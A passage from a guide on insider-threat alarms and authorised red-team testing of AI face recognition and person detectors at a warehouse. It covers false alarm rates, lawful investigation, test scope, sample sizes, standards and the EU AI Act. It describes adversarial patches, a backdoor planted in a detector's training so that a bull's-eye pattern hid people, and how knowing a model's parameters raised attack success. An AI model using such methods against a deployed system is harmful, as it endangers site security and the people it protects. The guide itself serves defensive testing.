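So 50 of the 54 people the alarm flags have done nothing wrong, even though it catches 80% of offenders and clears 99% of everyone else. Catching the fifth offender would raise the share of flagged people who are offenders only from about 7% to about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 44%, so a buyer should usually care more about false alarms than about a slightly better detection rate.

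The number of innocent people flagged grows over time. If the alarm runs every month and its errors are independent, an innocent employee has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99^12) of at least one false flag in a year, which amounts to more than 560 people. In practice, the same people may trigger it repeatedly, for example because they work nights, so fewer people would come under suspicion, but each of them more often.

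Computer security teams have long had this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a measurement in one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. It also proposes tracking the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. This measure is useful for the warehouse because a growing backlog means that staff no longer find the alarm informative.

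Vendors' summary scores can hide a false-positive rate high enough to make an alarm useless. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on invented insider cases. Two models had the same F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its accusations that are right. One had a false-positive rate of about 2% on ordinary activity and escalated three people for investigation, while the other had a rate of about 81% and escalated 41.

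A second check can help if it relies on different evidence. Suppose an investigator compares the 54 flagged people with another set of records, and this check also catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. On average, 3.2 offenders and 0.5 innocent people would remain, so about 86% of those left would be offenders. However, the two checks together would miss nearly two of the original five offenders. The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both treat night work as suspicious.

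### Investigating fairly and lawfully

An alarm that is right 7% of the time can justify looking at a record, but not suspending someone. An employer who dismissed all 54 people it flagged would dismiss 50 innocent ones. The investigator should look for ordinary explanations, such as a camera fault or a late update to the staff list, before telling the person's manager. If suspicion remains, the employee should hear the evidence and have a chance to answer it.

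A log usually identifies an account, not the person who used it. The contractor who impersonated a colleague in 2021 could have left records that pointed to that colleague. Camera footage, badge records or a witness may show who was at the keyboard. The administrator of the system under investigation should not collect the evidence, because they may have caused the problem or could alter the records.

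False alarms may also affect some groups of employees more than others. Grother and colleagues found that face recognition errors vary with age, sex and origin, so some groups may be refused more often or receive unusual scores. An alarm based on those scores would then direct suspicion at them. The owner should check whether flags are concentrated in particular groups, and record how each investigation ended to learn the real false alarm rate.

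The same logs show when each employee arrives, takes a break and goes home, so a manager may be tempted to use them for timekeeping or discipline. NIST forbids federal agencies to use the identity card for purposes inconsistent with the original ones, which include security and privacy protection. It also requires them to dispose of personal information under a stated retention policy. A private site could adopt the same limits. Short retention protects employees but can erase evidence of slow misuse, so the owner might keep records of changes to settings and enrolments for years and records of routine door entries for only a few weeks.

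Legal duties vary by jurisdiction. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people, and it restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. Illinois requires private companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face. In Germany, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor employees. An employer should therefore take legal advice before switching on an insider alarm, tell staff what it records, and offer another way to enter to anyone who can't agree to face recognition or doesn't have to.

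## Running an authorised red-team test

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack one of its systems, so that it can find the weaknesses before real attackers do. For the warehouse, such a test shows whether the chosen defences and controls work together on its own cameras, doors and guards, which no published experiment can show. Even armed forces lack this kind of evidence. In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced SABER, a programme to build a red team for AI systems in ground vehicles and drones. Its announcement, *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's internals. The programme's published rules are also useful to a civilian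 owner who has never commissioned a test.

### Authority, scope and safety

The person commissioning the test, here the warehouse's security manager, first needs written permission from everyone whose property or contract it affects. A landlord may control the car park, an outside company may watch the alarms, and the vendor's licence may forbid customers from examining the model. In 2019, a county sheriff in Iowa arrested two professional testers inside a courthouse at night, even though the state's court administration had hired them and they carried a letter to prove it. The county disputed the state's right to approve a break-in at a county building, and prosecutors took more than four months to drop the charges.

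The letter of authority should name the testers, the dates, the areas and the permitted methods, and give a telephone number that somebody will answer at any hour. The physical countermeasures in MITRE D3FEND include laser pointers, which can injure an eye or ruin a sensor, so the owner might allow patterns and disguises but ban lasers.

The test should cover more than the model. MITRE's policy memo *AI Red Teaming* (2024) includes the people who work with an AI system, and every part of its supply chain, among an attacker's possible targets. MITRE has also said that attackers typically don't try the AI first. The team should therefore be free to try a borrowed badge as well as a pattern designed to fool the model. If the badge works nine times in ten and the pattern once in fifty, the manager can see that badge misuse needs attention first.

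At least one supervisor in the control room has to know about the test, be able to stop it with an agreed phrase, and keep watching for a real intruder or a fire. The other guards usually shouldn't know, because a guard who expects a tester in an odd shirt will look for one. But not telling them is too dangerous if they carry weapons or if police respond to the alarms.

Testers who try to pass as another person should use the face of a colleague who has agreed to it, enrolled under an invented name with access only to the door under test. The cameras will also film employees who never agreed to take part. The manager can limit this by scheduling the test for quiet hours and setting a date for deleting the footage, and should promise in writing not to use it for discipline.

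The red team should test enrolment and settings on a copy of the system, because a corrupted reference image left in the live database would be a real security hole. Benton, a practitioner interviewed by Security Magazine, recommends a reference set-up that the team can restore after each scenario. He also advises putting the model's builders in the same room as the red team and the security staff. This helps with diagnosis, but the builders shouldn't decide what the red team may try.

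### Defining the failure and the measure of success

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells product teams to identify actions a model could take that would harm a customer, including physically. For a camera or a door, harmful failures to act matter as much. Before the test, the manager should describe each failure as an event that a witness could confirm, so that nobody can argue afterwards about what counted as a failure.

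| Failure under test | The attempt succeeds if | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected crossing | The tester reaches the loading bay and no alarm reaches the guard | Same person and route, ordinary clothes |
| Stranger admitted | The lock releases because the system matched the tester to someone else | Same person and badge, no pattern or disguise |
| Guard overloaded | The guard misses a staged intrusion during a run of false alarms | Same staged intrusion on a quiet night |
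| Enrolment tampering | Staff activate a corrupted reference on the test copy | Honest enrolment by the same staff |

Without the comparison run, the owner might blame a pattern for a failure that would have happened anyway. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme's first event, a month after the start, is mostly for measuring how the systems perform before anyone attacks them.

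For each attempt, an observer should note which part of the system failed. A crossing might succeed because the detector missed the tester, the alarm rule discarded two correct detections, or the guard was not watching, and each failure needs a different fix. SABER also counts effects on the human overseer's decisions and measures the computing resources the red team used. A warehouse could similarly record the hours of work each attack took. An attack that took specialists six weeks should rank lower in the risk register than one that took an afternoon, even if both succeed equally often.

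### Testing at several levels of knowledge

A single test with fully informed testers approximates the worst case, but it can't show how much of the danger comes from what they knew. If the testers are uninformed, a low success rate may only mean that they lacked a fact that forty people at the vendor know. Running the same attack at several levels of information addresses both problems. DARPA plans to do this in SABER, with "white-box, gray-box, black-box, and hidden-box levels of access". It doesn't define "hidden-box", but the question it was answering called this level "no box", so the team presumably gets no access to the model at all.

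The levels in *FACESEC* vary only what the attacker knows about the model. An insider may instead know the site, so the warehouse should vary both kinds of knowledge. Suppose the team makes 60 attempts to cross the car park under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| | No knowledge of the model | Copy of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the site | 1 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
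| Camera positions and alarm rules | 3 of 60 | 33 of 60 |

Knowing the site made almost no difference on its own, and the rise from 1 to 3 successes could easily be chance. When testers already had the parameters, knowing the site raised their success rate from 20% to 55%. Even with only 60 attempts in each condition, that 35-point gap is unlikely to be chance, though its true size could be from about 19 to 51 points. The owner of this system has good reason to insist that the vendor guard the parameter file, and to keep site plans away from the vendor's developers.

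An equally high success rate under every condition would be a reason to buy a better model. If the team had succeeded only once or twice under each condition, that could mean the system is strong or the team is weak. The manager can check by first asking the team to defeat an unprotected detector. If the team fails, its results don't show whether the warehouse system is strong.

Testers can't forget what they have learned, so a single team has to start with the least information and receive more at each stage. The team also gains practice as it goes, which makes the later stages look somewhat worse for the defender. Separate teams avoid this practice effect but may differ in skill. For most sites, a single team is probably the better compromise, provided it gets the same number of working days at each stage and the report mentions the practice effect.

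The fully informed stage needs the vendor's cooperation. A vendor that won't hand over the parameters may let the testers use them on an isolated machine at its own premises. If the vendor refuses that too, the owner can still test with the public base model, but the report should describe the worst case as untested.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the team makes 60 attempts at a door and every one fails. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is

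1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If an attack fails in all 60 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in twenty, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One success in 60 attempts would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. At five minutes each, 300 attempts take 25 hours, which is feasible at a staff entrance but slow in a car park if the attempts must be made in the dark.

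The arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent, and that condition is easy to break. If ten testers each try six times, and the system treats a given tester the same way every time, the 60 attempts give only ten independent results, and the limit is 26% rather than 5%. Adding people, days and lighting conditions is usually better than repeating the same walk.

A larger problem is that a determined attacker does not choose conditions at random. Suppose the team makes 300 attempts spread evenly over ten combinations of light and position, and succeeds 6 times, always in the same combination, perhaps when low sun falls on the lens. The overall success rate is 2%, but the rate in that combination is 6 out of 30, or 20%. A guard who has noticed how the sun affects that camera will make the attempt at that hour, so the 20% rate is the relevant one.

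Attackers can also try repeatedly. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 39% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts, if nobody responds to the failures. The owner should therefore report results for each condition as well as the average, and find out how many refusals at the door it takes before someone investigates.

The calculation puts an upper limit on the success rate only for this team's patterns on this version of the software. It does not cover attacks the team did not try, and a more skilled team might do better on its first attempt.

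### What public exercises have found

The best-known public exercise on face recognition is one by MITRE's own red team, which PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS catalogue, dates to 2020. The team succeeded in making a commercial face identification service return a chosen wrong answer. According to the *Case Studies Page* of the catalogue that later became ATLAS, the team had a valid account, which revealed the list of identities the service could recognise, and access to the interface through which customers submit images. It did not have the service's model, so it built a substitute from open data.

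In MITRE's description, the team alternated ordinary intrusion steps, such as using a valid account, with steps specific to machine learning. An owner can restrict accounts, limit the number of images each one may submit and review the logs without knowing anything about adversarial patches. The description omits how many attempts the team made and how many succeeded. The team also sent its images through the interface, so the exercise is weaker evidence about a camera that photographs a live person at a door.

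An exercise in the same catalogue, which Microsoft ran on one of its own internal services, is more instructive about insiders. The testers started with little more than a valid account and used it to find the model file and the necessary training data. They then had almost everything a developer would have, so they could work out their attack offline before replaying it against the live service. A red team that starts at a low knowledge level should therefore have permission to look for more, because the owner needs to know how quickly an ordinary user could move from one level to the next.

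In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (2021), Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory studied which conditions decide whether an adversarial patch works. They varied how much the test conditions differed from those they had prepared the patch for. The patch's apparent size in the image mattered most. A red-team test therefore needs to include attempts at the point where people pass closest to the camera, even if they spend most of their time farther away.

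Drenkow and colleagues also planted a hidden flaw in a common object detector by tampering with its training. When a person appeared together with a bull's-eye pattern, the detector reported a teddy bear. It gave the right answer when the pattern was absent or appeared beside any other object. Neither an ordinary accuracy test nor a red team that only made patches against the finished model would have exposed the flaw. To find it, a tester would have to inspect the training data or happen to try the right symbol. The researchers present the work as a way to understand and defend these systems, and name attacks on whole systems as a subject for later research.

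GARD, the older of two relevant DARPA programmes, worked on defences. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* says that evaluations often rely on simplistic measures that may have little to do with security, and describes a testbed built around realistic scenarios instead. GARD's researchers released the testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and training material. They also used a public collection of photographs showing real printed patches, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported in March 2024 that DARPA had passed the programme's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The tools are free, so a customer can reasonably ask whether a vendor has used them, but using them can't replace a test at the installed camera.

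SABER is the newer programme and tests complete systems. Each event lasts at least seven days, on site, and the red team must deal with several sensors at once. It may attack software and communication links, but only to affect the AI. The testers will share their findings with the defending team, but improving the defences is outside the programme. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the work as under way. DARPA's *SABER* sets out aims but no results, and it calls the operational security risks of these systems "largely unknown". SABER also excludes large language models, so even its eventual results may have little bearing on a vision-language model in a control room.

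### What a presentation attack test covers

Vendors of face recognition doors often advertise a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing how well biometric systems detect presentation attacks. A laboratory tries several kinds of attack object, such as printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. It reports the share of each kind that the detection software wrongly classifies as a genuine person, and how often the software flags genuine users. When the laboratory tests the complete system, it can also report how often an impostor gets past both the detection software and the face comparison, which is the figure an owner most needs.

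Under the standard, the headline result is the success rate of the most effective kind of attack object, not the average across all kinds. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of three kinds. Photographs never get through, masks get through 3 times and patterned glasses get through 45 times. The average is about 11%, but the headline result is 30%. If the laboratory had left out the glasses, the headline result for the same product would have been 2%.

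The laboratory therefore decides whether such a test covers adversarial patches. The standard's definition of a presentation attack is broad enough to include them, because it covers anything shown to the sensor in order to interfere with the system. But the standard prescribes no list of attack objects and no pass mark, so a vendor can truthfully report a test that included no adversarial patches. The owner should ask which attack objects the laboratory used and what it knew about the model. The standard does not cover a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector in a car park, because the detector takes no biometric measurement.

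NIST's evaluations leave a similar gap. Its regular face recognition tests measure errors on ordinary photographs. In 2023 it published an evaluation of software for detecting presentation attacks in images, covering impersonation and attempts to avoid recognition. The attacks included silicone masks and replayed photographs, but NIST reported no separate result for computed patterns. In both programmes NIST runs developers' software on stored images, so nobody adapts an attack to the product under test, and the results don't reflect the owner's camera, lighting or threshold.

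A newer European standard, CEN 18099, deals with injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the software. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that the identity company iProov urges customers to choose vendors tested against the standard. iProov has a commercial interest in this advice. The standard also mainly matters for remote identity checks. For the warehouse, the comparable risk is an administrator or installer who can reach the cable between the door camera and the server. A test for masks or patches would not reveal this risk.

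### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Vendors must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate", but it doesn't prescribe a red-team test, a success rate or a number of attempts.

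Many cameras and doors fall outside these rules. The high-risk biometric category covers remote identification, categorising people by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems used only to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and the Act's introductory text gives security access to premises as an example. A door that compares an employee's face with the one stored for her badge is therefore exempt from the biometric category, but a camera that identifies people as they cross the car park probably isn't. A door that searches all the stored faces for a match is harder to classify, but the Act defines remote identification as working without a person's active involvement, and an employee who stops and looks into a reader is actively involved. A detector that only finds human figures isn't remote identification, because it doesn't identify anyone.

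A vendor may not avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product in two. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends, so an owner who plans to use a door product to watch the car park should take legal advice first.

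The requirements do not yet apply to these systems. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk list that includes biometrics. Products already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Where public authorities are the intended users, vendors and users have until 2 August 2030. The date was moved partly because the technical standards are late, so nobody yet knows exactly what evidence will satisfy Article 15. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the provisions and hope to inform the forthcoming standards and measurement methods.

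Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An outsider wearing an adversarial pattern fits that description, even if an employee told him which model to target, but an administrator with every permission fits it poorly. The passage on adversarial examples has no such limit, so a careful vendor would test against informed attackers too. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes recorded robustness tests as evidence. An owner can ask for those records now, whether or not the law applies to the product.

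### Reporting, repair and retest

The test report should list every attempt, including failures, with the software version, settings, conditions and what the testers knew. It works best as two documents. The main report should give managers the success rates, consequences and proposed repairs. A separate annex should explain how the attacks worked and go only to the people doing the repairs.

A weakness in the vendor's model can affect other customers too, so the vendor should hear about it at once and have time to fix it before anyone publishes. The *Case Studies Page* asks contributors to practise responsible disclosure and to make sure they have permission to share an attack. MITRE wants the US government to publish its red-team reports where appropriate, to build trust. A private site has less reason to publish, but it could share its success rates and fixes with similar sites and leave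 out the patterns.

After a repair, the team should repeat the attack that worked and then attack the repaired system knowing what has changed, as in the adaptive tests described earlier. The retest needs enough attempts to show whether the repair worked. If an attack succeeded 20% of the time and the repair did nothing, there would still be about an 11% chance that ten new attempts all failed. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.1%. The manager should also count how many employees the system refuses after the repair, since a higher threshold can improve the retest results while shutting out more employees.

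MITRE warns that repairs make a system "safer" only in the areas the team investigated, not "safe" in general, and recommends repeating the tests for as long as the system is in use. For the warehouse, a new model, a moved camera or a changed alarm rule is a better reason to retest than a scheduled date.

### When the testers become insiders

By the end of the test, the red team knows which model the site runs, where the cameras fail and which guard ignores one of the screens. It may also have an object that opens the door. Under CISA's definition, the testers are insiders and remain so after their contract ends. The owner should therefore screen them before the test as carefully as it would screen an administrator. SABER requires a secret-level security clearance for its events, and DARPA reviews any publication in advance. A warehouse doesn't need controls this strict, but the same reasoning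 applies.

Each test object should have a number, and one named person should sign it out and back in. A photograph of a test object can be as sensitive as the object, because someone may be able to print a usable copy from it. Testers should therefore leave their own phones outside and use a camera that stays with the test material. The files used to print a pattern need the same protection as the print.

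Copies of the model are even more dangerous. If the testers worked on the vendor's premises, there may be no copy. Otherwise, the contract should require encrypted storage on a machine dedicated to the test, a list of everyone who opened the file, and written confirmation that the file and all backups have been deleted.

The retest needs the original objects, so the owner can keep one sealed set in a safe under two people's control, with a date for its destruction. The testers shred the rest on the last day in front of a witness. The test identities, temporary badges and accounts must also be removed. A forgotten test face would still open the door, so the manager should check the enrolment database herself.
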